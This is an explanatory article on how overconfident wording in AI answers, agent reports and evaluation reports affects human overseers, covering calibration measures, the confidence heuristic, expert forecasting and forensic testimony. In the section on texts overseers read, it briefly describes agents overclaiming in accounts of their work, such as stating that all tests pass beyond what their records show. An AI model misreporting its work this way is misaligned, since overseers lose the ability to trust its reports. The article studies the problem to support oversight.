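# Overconfident wording in AI outputs and evaluation reports, and its effect on human oversight

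## What does it mean for wording to be overconfident?

Wording is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than the speaker's evidence supports. This matters for AI oversight because overseers, the people who decide whether to accept, reject, check or release an AI output or system, work largely from text. They seldom have time to repeat the work behind what they read, so they judge its reliability partly from the phrasing, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic.

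Suppose an overseer is approving answers for a reference guide, and a language model has given the capital of Mauritania. She does not know the capital herself and can look up only a few of the answers on her list. The model might have written "It's Nouakchott," "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott," or "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." All three give the same correct answer, but an overseer who relies on the wording will look up the hedged one and approve the one that claims certainty without checking it.

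In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the opening words of an AI system's replies to hard questions about capitals, with the answers cut off. Nearly 90% chose to rely on the reply when it opened with a booster (wording that expresses certainty), while about 90% chose to look the answer up when it opened with a hedge (wording that expresses doubt). Flat openings such as "The answer is" drew nearly as much reliance as boosters, so plain statements are not a neutral midpoint between the two. The participants saw no answers, so content cannot explain their choices. Prior trust in AI systems might partly explain them, because a reader who already expects the system to be right needs no booster to rely on it.

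### Tone, stated probability and content

Confident tone is wording that signals certainty, regardless of the evidence. Boosters such as "certainly" strengthen a claim, and hedges such as "I think" weaken it. Some papers call these strengtheners and weakeners. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) adds evidential markers, phrases such as "according to Wikipedia" or "I heard" that indicate the source of a claim and can make it sound more or less certain.

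A stated probability has a fixed meaning. Of all the claims made with "I am 95% certain," 95 in 100 should be true. Tone has no fixed numerical meaning. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people boost a statement to persuade and hedge it to be polite, and that listeners allow for this. It cites an experiment in which readers took "possible" to mean a higher likelihood for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. To compare tone with accuracy, researchers therefore first have to score how certain a sentence sounds, usually on a scale of decisiveness from 0 to 1.

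Content is what the text claims about the world, and its truth is independent of both tone and number. "Perhaps the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" is false but tentatively worded. True content worded too confidently is harder to notice. For example, a test report might read: "In 40 attempts, the model never produced a working exploit. The result was the same every time." Both sentences may be true, in which case a fact-checker going line by line would find nothing to correct. But a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts would still fail all 40 in about one in twenty such tests. A reader who concludes that the model cannot write exploits has taken that belief from the tone and the missing qualification.

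A model also has an intrinsic confidence, which researchers estimate from its internal probabilities or from how consistently it repeats an answer. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, stress that users normally see only the wording, not the intrinsic confidence. The two often differ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models had assigned to those answers. Across eight classification tasks, the average correlation on individual items was weak, at 0.135.

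Some researchers treat agreement between a model's wording and its intrinsic confidence as a goal in itself. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls this "faithful calibration" and distinguishes it from agreement with the facts. The distinction matters for oversight because a model that is internally 95% sure of answers that are right only 70% of the time can report its confidence faithfully and still mislead an overseer.

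### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a standard reference in machine learning, defines perfect calibration as a condition on every level of confidence. If $\hat{Y}$ is the system's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence, then

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

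No finite set of answers can test this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In the notation of *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the measure, it is

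$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin.

The Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the stated probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, with 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one:

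$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better on both measures.

If 100 answers are each phrased as 95% certain and 70 are correct, they all fall into one bin with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.70, so the ECE is 0.25. For the Brier score, each correct answer contributes $(0.95-1)^2 = 0.0025$ and each incorrect one $(0.95-0)^2 = 0.9025$, which average to 0.27 over the 100 answers. If the same answers had been phrased as 70% certain, the ECE would have been zero and the Brier score 0.21. The difference between the two Brier scores is 0.0625 before rounding, the square of the 0.25 gap between confidence and accuracy, and it comes entirely from the overconfident wording because the answers are the same in both cases.

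Restating the answers at 70% fixes calibration, but it does not help the overseer find the 30 wrong ones, because every answer still carries the same number. She also needs discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct claims from incorrect ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC). *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

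A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. If the model had put 95% on each of the 70 correct answers and 85% on each of the 30 incorrect ones, its AUC would be a perfect 1, but its ECE, with bins ten points wide, would be 0.29, worse than before. An overseer who noticed that the incorrect answers all had the lower confidence could catch every error, but one who believed the stated percentages would expect about 92 correct answers out of 100. The Brier score, which depends on both discrimination and calibration, would be 0.22.

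In practice, one of the two properties can improve without the other. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), ten models judged whether answers were true while the languages of the question, answer and judging prompt varied. On two question sets, asking for the answer in the same language as the question or the judging prompt raised AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03 but did not lower ECE.

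Discrimination can also be lost when a model's explanations leave out some of the information inside the model that would help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the internal probabilities of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, separated its right and wrong multiple-choice answers with an AUC of 0.751. People who read the model's ordinary explanations and then estimated how likely each answer was to be correct did so with an AUC of 0.589.

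Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins, so a score of 0.25 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture, and you can tell which only by looking at the individual bins. The average can also hide a dangerous gap in a small bin. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin.

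Studies of wording often use a simpler figure, the share of answers containing boosters (phrases such as "I'm certain") that are wrong. Zhou and colleagues put it at 47% on average for nine models they queried in 2023. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports 15.22% for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Both studies drew on the same multiple-choice benchmark but used different prompts and languages, so the drop is not a reliable measure of progress. Converting an error rate into a calibration gap also requires deciding what probability a booster expresses. GPT-4o is almost exactly calibrated if readers take "I'm certain" to mean 85%, but overconfident by 14 points if they take it to mean 99%.

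### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean different things, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts into three types. Overestimation is believing that one did better than one did, as when a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. The classic test asks people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, and their ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

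Overconfident wording is a form of overprecision. An evaluator who writes that a model is certainly safe to release leaves too little room for being wrong, even if she does not think highly of her own skill or believe that she tests better than her rivals. The distinction matters in practice because the three kinds of overconfidence do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe that they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both tendencies reverse. Moore and Healy found no such reversal for overprecision. Asking the question in different ways changed its size but did not turn it into underprecision.

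They also point out that when a researcher asks how sure someone is of a single answer, excessive certainty counts as both overestimation and overprecision, because being too sure of an answer means overrating both one's performance on it and the accuracy of one's belief. Most calibration studies of language models also measure confidence one answer at a time, so their results show that confidence exceeds accuracy, but not how much of the excess is of each kind.

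### False acceptance and false rejection

An overseer can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is passing an incorrect output, and the false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect outputs she passes. A false rejection is turning down a correct output or sending it for an unnecessary check. Boosters that make her more willing to accept any output, correct or not, reduce false rejections and increase false acceptances. Psychologists call this a criterion shift, since her ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones does not change.

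How certain a reader should be before relying on an answer depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the scored rounds of Zhou and colleagues' experiment, participants gained one point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on an incorrect answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Under this scoring, participants gain on average by relying on any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as harmful as checking a right one, the threshold rises to 90%.

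Inflated confidence does harm when it leads an overseer to accept a claim she would otherwise have checked. In the earlier example of 100 answers, if a false acceptance is as bad as a needless check, she accepts them all whether they are labeled 95% or 70%, so the inflated figure changes nothing. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad, the 95% label still leads her to accept them all, and the 30 wrong answers cause 270 units of harm. An accurate label of 70% would have led her to check them all, and the 70 needless checks would have caused 70 units of harm.

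Excessive hedging is also harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues note that users may come to doubt accurate information when a model that is internally confident hedges. Zhou and colleagues tested hedging in a version of their game in which the AI system hedged five correct answers during the first twenty of fifty rounds, and participants' scores fell in those rounds. Scores also fell in the version with confidently worded wrong answers, and in that version the loss persisted after the system's wording had become accurate again. Only 25 people were recruited for each version, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

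In real oversight work, needless checks take time that the overseer could have spent on claims that are actually wrong. If every sentence carries a hedge, the hedges no longer separate weak claims from strong ones, and a sensible reader will start to skip them. Hedging can also protect the writer while making the text less useful to the reader. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* observes that speakers choose their wording partly by how much accountability they will accept. A writer who hedges every claim is hard to blame when one turns out to be wrong. The remedy for overconfident wording is therefore to match the wording to the evidence, which in some places means sounding surer.

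### The texts that overseers read

Overseers encounter overconfident wording in three kinds of text. The first is a model's answer, which makes a claim about the world, such as the name of a capital. The second is an agent's account of its work. An agent is a model that carries out tasks in many steps, and at the end it may write that it fixed the bug and that all tests pass. The third is an evaluator's report, in which a person or organisation that tested an AI system assesses it for others to act on, often drawing a general conclusion from a limited set of trials.

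The measures above suit model answers best, because calibration is a property of many claims taken together, and a researcher can collect and grade thousands of trivia answers. An agent's account covers a single job, but the system usually leaves a record of commands and results. An overclaim is a statement that goes beyond what the speaker's own records or evidence support, so an overseer who has the time can identify one by checking the account against that record, without any statistics. Evaluators' reports are the hardest to assess. They appear one at a time, each on a different system, and if a report concludes that a model will not cause serious harm, years may pass before anyone can grade that conclusion. To judge whether such a report is overconfident, a reader has to compare the strength of its wording with the tests behind it.

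## Why do people take confidence as a sign of knowledge?

People take confidence as a sign of knowledge because it often is one. A colleague who has read the file usually sounds surer than one who is guessing, so a listener who cannot check the facts still learns something from the tone. How much she should trust it depends on how often the speaker sounds just as sure when wrong, which she seldom knows.

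### What confident wording is worth

Suppose an overseer gives a claim a 0.70 chance of being correct before she sees how the speaker has worded it. The speaker uses confident wording for 80% of correct claims and 40% of wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confident}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.70}{0.80 \times 0.70 + 0.40 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.56}{0.68} \approx 0.82.$$

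Out of 100 claims, 68 sound confident, and 56 of those are correct. Only 14 of the other 32 are correct, so when a claim does not sound confident, she should lower her belief that it is correct to 0.44.

If the speaker uses confident wording for 80% of wrong claims, the same rate as for correct ones, the wording doesn't help distinguish them, and the listener's belief should stay at 0.70. If she still raises it to 0.82, she will expect about 66 of the 80 confident claims in every 100 to be correct, but only 56 will be.

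Suppose a needless check does one unit of harm and accepting a wrong claim does three, so a listener should accept a claim only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. If the speaker's tone is informative, 12 of the 68 confident claims are wrong, so accepting them all does 36 units of harm, while checking them all does 56. If the tone is uninformative, 24 of the 80 confident claims are wrong, so accepting them all does 72 units of harm, while checking them all still does 56. The habit of accepting confident claims therefore reduces harm by 20 units with the first speaker and increases it by 16 with the second.

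The calculation also separates the effect of tone from prior trust. Confident wording doubles the overseer's odds that a claim is correct, because it is twice as common among correct claims as among wrong ones. The 0.70 is her trust before she reads the sentence. A more suspicious overseer who starts at 0.30 would end at 0.46 after reading the same sentence, and one who starts at 0.95 would rise only to 0.97.

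### Shared interests and reputation

Confident wording is informative only if speakers mostly keep it for what they know. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, trace the confidence heuristic, the tendency to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, to a theoretical model by Thomas and McFadyen in which speakers do this. Suppose two friends want to eat at the better of two restaurants, and one of them has heard about both from her sister. She speaks more confidently, her friend defers to her, and they end up at the better place even if she never explains why. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that this is an efficient way to exchange information when people want the same outcome but know different amounts. The model does not cover a used-car dealer who promises five more years of good driving, because the dealer gains from the sale whether or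 not the promise is true.

Concern for reputation can discourage speakers from overstating their confidence, even when their interests differ from their listeners'. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, describe expressed confidence as a commitment. A speaker who sounds sure is more likely to be believed but loses more reputation if the claim turns out to be false, so a speaker with weak evidence has a reason to hedge. Reputation has this effect only if listeners find out about errors and remember who made them. The account also fits a colleague better than a language model, which has no reputation of its own to lose when a user catches a mistake, although its developer's reputation may suffer.

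Pulford and colleagues tested whether people who know more are more confident, and whether their confidence persuades others. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. On most trials, one partner had a good computer-made likeness of the target and the other had a poor one, and neither could see the other's. Each earned 40p if both chose the target, 20p if they agreed on someone else, and nothing if they disagreed. Students with the poor likeness picked the target 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner, compared with 7% for people who had worked alone with the same likeness in a pilot study. The discussion made students with the good likeness slightly less accurate. They picked the target on 66% of trials, compared with 73% for people who had worked alone with it.

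The effect was larger when pairs matched simple shapes for size, which leaves little to argue about. The better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials and the other partner on 8%. A third experiment, with 78 students, gave nearly the same result whether the pairs talked face to face or typed messages from separate rooms, so the heuristic does not seem to depend on tone of voice or eye contact.

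These experiments show that deference can work well, but not that the partners' wording was what persuaded people. The researchers varied what each partner knew and let the partners express it as they liked. In the typed chats, partners rarely discussed how confident they were, and the better-informed one usually proposed an answer first. Across both channels, people with strong evidence proposed first on 73% of trials, and people who often proposed first also tended to get their way when their evidence was weak. An overseer reading a finished answer cannot see who hesitated. Personality may also cause the heuristic to fail, since among students with weak evidence, the more dominant and less open-minded ones persuaded their partners more often.

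### Equal accuracy, unequal confidence

According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone showed college students two fictional advisers' estimates of the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. Both advisers predicted the same number of stocks correctly, but one was more confident, giving more extreme probabilities. Two thirds of the students would have preferred to hire that adviser, and most thought that adviser was more knowledgeable.

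According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the two advisers always favored the same outcome, but the overconfident one expressed 15 points more confidence, saying 80%, for instance, where the other said 65%. Both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks. The students saw the outcomes, so they had some evidence that the more confident adviser was claiming too much.

They may have missed it because they judged the stocks one at a time. Suppose the moderate adviser had said 75% every time and the bolder one 90%. The bolder adviser would have been closer to the truth on 18 stocks and further from it on six, so anyone who counted the closer forecasts would have preferred that adviser. The moderate adviser would have had the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.21, because the score penalizes large misses heavily. Price and Stone raised a related possibility, that the students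 liked the extreme forecasts because those forecasts distinguished more sharply between the stocks.

### When confident errors come to light

Confident speakers can lose their advantage when they are caught in an error. Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues found this with fictional eyewitnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). An error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and afterward the less confident witness could seem more credible. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Participants favored the witness who had been sure when right and unsure when wrong, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices.

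According to the calibration hypothesis, listeners presume that a speaker's confidence is justified until they learn something about the speaker's record, and then they judge by how well confidence and accuracy have matched. ("Calibration" is used more loosely here than in machine learning, because it includes discrimination, or being sure when right and unsure when wrong.) Listeners may also consider the speaker's evidence. Pozzi and Mazzarella describe a witness who confidently names the wrong passenger because the man has an identical twin, and another who names the right passenger without having seen his face. In their experiments, strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who had been wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in one who had been right.

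The confidence heuristic and the calibration hypothesis make the same prediction when listeners know nothing about a speaker's record. They differ once the record is available, so Sah and colleagues designed two studies to test that case. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, received a fictional adviser's estimate with a confidence rating, and could then revise their guess. They earned lottery tickets for accuracy. Confidence ratings averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unconfident ones, and each adviser was either right five times in a row or wrong five times in a row.

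In the first study, 184 participants estimated weights from ten photographs and learned the true weight after each of the first five. Sounding confident raised the average credibility rating of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered that of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23. In the second study, some of the 377 participants were told how accurate the adviser had been, some could find out by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph, and some could not find out. The table shows how far participants moved toward the advice, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it fully.

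| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Effect of the adviser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) | 0.82 if accurate, 0.53 if not |
| Costly | 0.77 | 0.54 | Not significant |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | None (0.77 if accurate, 0.79 if not) |

When participants had free feedback, an adviser's influence depended on accuracy. Without feedback, they could not tell good advisers from bad ones, and influence depended on confidence instead. Participants rated a confident adviser of unknown accuracy well below one they knew to be accurate (3.54 against 4.41), yet they moved about as far toward the confident adviser's advice. An overseer who reports only moderate trust in a source may therefore still follow it closely.

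The costly condition is the closest to ordinary oversight, where checking is possible but takes time. Participants bought feedback on a confident adviser an average of 0.63 times out of five, and on an unconfident one 1.58 times. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often they bought it. Checking confident claims less often is sensible if confidence is informative, but it also makes a listener less likely to discover when it isn't. Participants who never bought feedback moved 0.83 of the way toward confident advisers and 0.42 of the way toward unconfident ones, while those who bought some moved equally far toward both. That comparison is weaker evidence because participants chose whether to buy feedback, and the buyers may have been more careful people to begin with.

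Access to feedback therefore accounts for most of the disagreement. It doesn't explain Price and Stone's result, since their students saw how every stock turned out. Sah and colleagues point out that those students made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they had less reason to track accuracy. The excess confidence was also only 15 points, whereas an adviser in the weight study could claim 95% confidence and be wrong every time. Feedback seems to correct gross overconfidence quickly, but not milder cases.

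### Correcting for overconfidence, but too little

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured how far such correction goes. Eighty-nine people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, rated their confidence, saw the judgment and confidence of an openly artificial adviser, and made a final decision. They learned the right answer after every trial. Participants completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers. Some advisers were 20 percentage points more or less accurate than the participant, others were equally accurate but 20 points more or less confident, and others differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A Bayesian model calculated the best possible decision from the information the participant had at each point.

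Participants discounted overconfident advisers, but much less than was optimal under the model. In the first experiment, an extra point of average confidence increased an adviser's influence almost as much as an extra point of accuracy (the fitted slopes were 0.28 and 0.29). In the second, the researchers told participants their own and the adviser's accuracy and confidence before each block, but participants' use of advice came no closer to the optimum overall. Publishing a source's error rate may therefore not be enough to make readers adjust for its tone.

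The same participants also used too little advice. They moved only 0.36 of the way toward advisers who were on average as accurate as they were, when equal weighting would have been 0.50. They also gave too little weight to an adviser's confidence on individual trials, even when it was a good guide to accuracy. So people give too much weight to a source's overall confidence and too little to how that confidence varies from one claim to the next, which could help them find errors. However, the advisers gave numerical ratings, and wording may not have quite the same effect.

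People rely on others' confidence most when they are unsure themselves. In *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026), 203 Americans estimated how many animals they had seen in a picture, and 213 predicted how states would vote in the 2020 presidential election. Each participant then saw another person's estimate and confidence and could revise their own estimate, with no feedback until the end. In the animal task, a confident peer moved unsure participants 0.12 further toward the peer's estimate than an unconfident peer did, but moved confident participants only 0.05 further. In the election task, the figures were 0.08 and 0.05. The largest average shift in any condition was among unsure participants who saw a confident peer's estimate in the animal task, who moved halfway toward it.

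It is partly rational for confident wording to sway people more when they are less sure of the answer. Under Bayes' rule, wording that raises a belief from 0.70 to 0.82 would raise a belief of 0.95 only to about 0.97. But this gives tone the most influence over the people least able to notice an error, and overseers often consult an AI system or an outside evaluator because they do not know the answer.

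### Overseers who seldom learn the answer

Most overseers work in conditions closer to those where Sah and colleagues made feedback costly or unavailable than to those where it was free. Someone who approves a model's answer about a foreign capital may never hear whether it was right. Sah and colleagues note that the predictions of consultants and politicians are often hard to grade because they are too vague, too conditional or too far from being settled. Little then stops experts from overstating their confidence when they would gain by it. Separate experiments are needed to show how far AI-written text produces the same deference, but nothing in the human results suggests that overseers without feedback would correct for overconfidence on their own.

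Checking only the claims that sound doubtful can increase misplaced trust in the confident ones. Consider again the speaker who uses confident wording for 80% of right and wrong claims alike, so that the wording carries no information. An overseer who believes the wording is informative accepts the 80 confident claims, 24 of which are wrong, and checks the other 20. She expects about nine of those 20 to be correct and finds that 14 are. She could naturally conclude that the speaker is better than she had thought and trust the confident claims even more.

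To discover this, she has to check some of the confident claims too, chosen at random. Even then, the difference between 82% and 70% accuracy is easy to miss in a small sample. She needs about 55 checks before that 12-point gap is twice the typical sampling error.

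## How well calibrated are expert assessors?

Experts' calibration varies widely between fields. Some forecasters are slightly less confident than their record justifies, while others are wrong in a quarter of the cases they call certain. An overseer therefore cannot judge how far to trust confident wording just from knowing that the speaker is an expert.

### Forecasts scored against outcomes

The best-known evidence of poor calibration among experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which compared about 28,000 forecasts with what later happened. The forecasts came from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain did not happen. Experts who explained the world through one big theory did worse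 than those who drew on several. The experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than less prominent ones.

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions, such as long-range political forecasts, and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. Simple arithmetic can produce it. Someone who always says she is 80% confident looks overconfident by 15 points on questions she gets right 65% of the time, and underconfident by 12 points on questions she gets right 92% of the time. The psychologist Peter Juslin argued that researchers create much of the effect by choosing unusually tricky questions, and that people are well calibrated on questions drawn at random from a natural setting. Overconfidence on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence on another.

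By contrast, Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that intelligence analysts were well calibrated. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* scored 1,514 forecasts from about six years of reports by a Canadian intelligence unit. Calibration was very good, and where the stated probabilities were off, they were mostly too cautious. Discrimination, the ability to separate events that happened from events that didn't, was also very good, and senior analysts were better at it than junior ones. In the magazine Policy Options, Mandel and Barnes reported that analysts were even more underconfident on harder forecasts than on easier ones, the opposite of the hard–easy effect. They also pointed out that it is difficult for analysts to be overconfident when they are right most of the time.

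Tetlock put questions to his experts, whereas Mandel and Barnes took forecasts that analysts had decided to include in their reports, so the analysts may have chosen easy topics. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 (56%) used probability words that the researchers could convert into numbers. Calibration was again very good, with some underconfidence, and the reports' most authoritative judgments were as accurate as the rest. Easy topics therefore do not seem to be the main explanation for the good calibration, although the result covers only the forecasts that the researchers could convert.

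### What good calibration depends on

Calibration tends to be best when people make many similar judgments, state them as probabilities and soon learn the outcomes. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, then makes another forecast. Tetlock later helped to run a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament in which the organizers scored every forecast. Participants were overconfident by only about 3%, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1%.

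Practice in one subject may not help in another. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes a training program in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received feedback on their calibration each time. Overconfidence fell from 6.3 to 2.0 percentage points, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. Participants apparently learned to make a simple adjustment to their confidence estimates, and the benefit did not carry over to probability tasks with different content.

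Feedback does not explain every case. Mandel and Barnes note that nobody before them had made a concerted effort to measure the accuracy of a large set of intelligence forecasts, so regular scoring probably doesn't explain why their analysts were well calibrated. The analysts may have been cautious because their readers would remember a confident error, but a study of one unit can't test that.

### Forensic hair comparison

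Forensic hair examiners had almost none of these advantages. They used a microscope to compare hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects, and before DNA testing they rarely had an independent way to learn whether two similar hairs came from the same person. A conviction might have seemed to confirm the match, even if the jury had convicted because of the examiner's testimony.

In 2012, after several exonerations in cases that had relied on hair comparison, the US Justice Department began reviewing the FBI's past work. The FBI carried out the review with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. They identified nearly 3,000 cases, all from before 2000, when the FBI made DNA testing of hair routine. The reviewers read transcripts of the examiners' testimony for cases that went to trial, and the original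 laboratory reports for guilty pleas.

By April 2015, a review of the FBI's microscopic hair analysis had covered about 500 cases. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* reports that examiners testified against the defendant in 268 trials and made erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96%. At least 35 of those defendants received the death penalty, and the review found errors in 33 of their cases. According to the joint announcement in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), 26 of 28 examiners had made erroneous statements in testimony or reports.

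The reviewers looked for three kinds of overstatement. As Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis: here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) explains, some examiners stated or implied that a hair could have come from only one person, although hairs are not distinctive enough for that. Others attached a probability to the match. Still others cited the number of hairs they had examined in their careers as if it showed how reliable the match was.

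The probabilities had no basis because nobody knew how common any type of hair was. *FBI hair analysis problems reveal limits of forensic science* (2015) notes that no national database of hair specimens existed. If one person in 1,000 had hair that an examiner could not distinguish from the suspect's, a city of 500,000 would contain about 500 such people. An examiner who correctly said that the hairs looked alike could still mislead the jury by adding that the hair was the suspect's.

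The 96% figure is the share of trials with at least one erroneous statement. It does not measure how many of the examiners' statements were wrong, how many hairs came from someone else, or how many defendants were innocent. The review also did not test how much the wording influenced juries, which had usually heard other evidence, and it covered only part of the problem. The Death Penalty Information Center's *FBI acknowledges flawed forensic testimony* notes that FBI examiners had trained hundreds of state and local analysts in the same techniques.

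### Neglecting the reasons against

An expert may overstate her confidence because she misjudges her evidence or because she gains by sounding sure. The remedies differ, since better reasoning won't help someone who knows she is exaggerating.

Koriat and colleagues tested whether people misjudge their evidence because they neglect reasons against their own answer. They analyzed responses from 68 paid volunteers, who chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers also gave the probability that they were right. For ten more questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, so overconfidence fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points. The fall in overconfidence was statistically significant,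 though the rise in accuracy alone was not.

In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The calibration score in the table is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Reason written | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration score, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
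| For the chosen answer | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| Against the chosen answer | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Writing a reason in favor made almost no difference, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Only the group that wrote a reason against showed a statistically significant improvement in calibration. The group that wrote one of each also improved by 0.006, so this experiment alone is poor evidence that asking for both is worse. However, Koriat and colleagues also asked 44 people to write both reasons before choosing an answer, and found no improvement. They noticed that when people wrote both, the reason against often just qualified the reason in favor.

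In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the strength of the first reason they gave for their answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason they gave against it (−0.02). So people can write down a serious objection and still ignore it when deciding how sure to be. Both experiments used general-knowledge questions and volunteers recruited through a student newspaper, so experts working in their own field might respond differently.

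### Why experts avoid saying "I don't know"

Even an expert who judges her evidence perfectly may have reason to misreport it if her career depends on looking competent. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, an expert who wants only to be thought able receives private information and makes a report. An evaluator later learns the truth, compares it with the report and decides how able the expert is.

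Suppose investors believe that a company has an 80% chance of meeting its sales target. An analyst's private information, which is right 70% of the time, suggests that the company will miss it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it will meet the target is still

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63.$$

If the investors will judge her only by whether her prediction was right, she does better to predict success and leave out the warning. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when information can have many degrees of strength, experts judged this way can almost never report everything they know.

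In several of their examples, as in this one, experts have an incentive to shift their stated estimates toward what the audience already expects. Experts are instead tempted to exaggerate when they know how able they are and the audience takes their stated estimates at face value. Better-informed experts hold more extreme views on average, so a weaker expert can look better informed by taking a more extreme position. Fully rational listeners would allow for this, so they would lose information but would not be systematically misled. Real listeners may be misled, because they discount overconfident advisers too little.

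Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, add the possibility that a question has no available answer, as when a consultant is asked to estimate demand from data that cannot reveal it. In their model, a competent expert learns the answer if the question is answerable and otherwise recognizes that it is not. An incompetent expert learns neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable. The client cannot tell competent and incompetent experts apart.

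Suppose that half of experts are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. If every expert were honest, those who said "I don't know" would include all the incompetent ones and the competent ones facing unanswerable questions. The client's belief that such an expert is competent would be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5} = 0.375.$$

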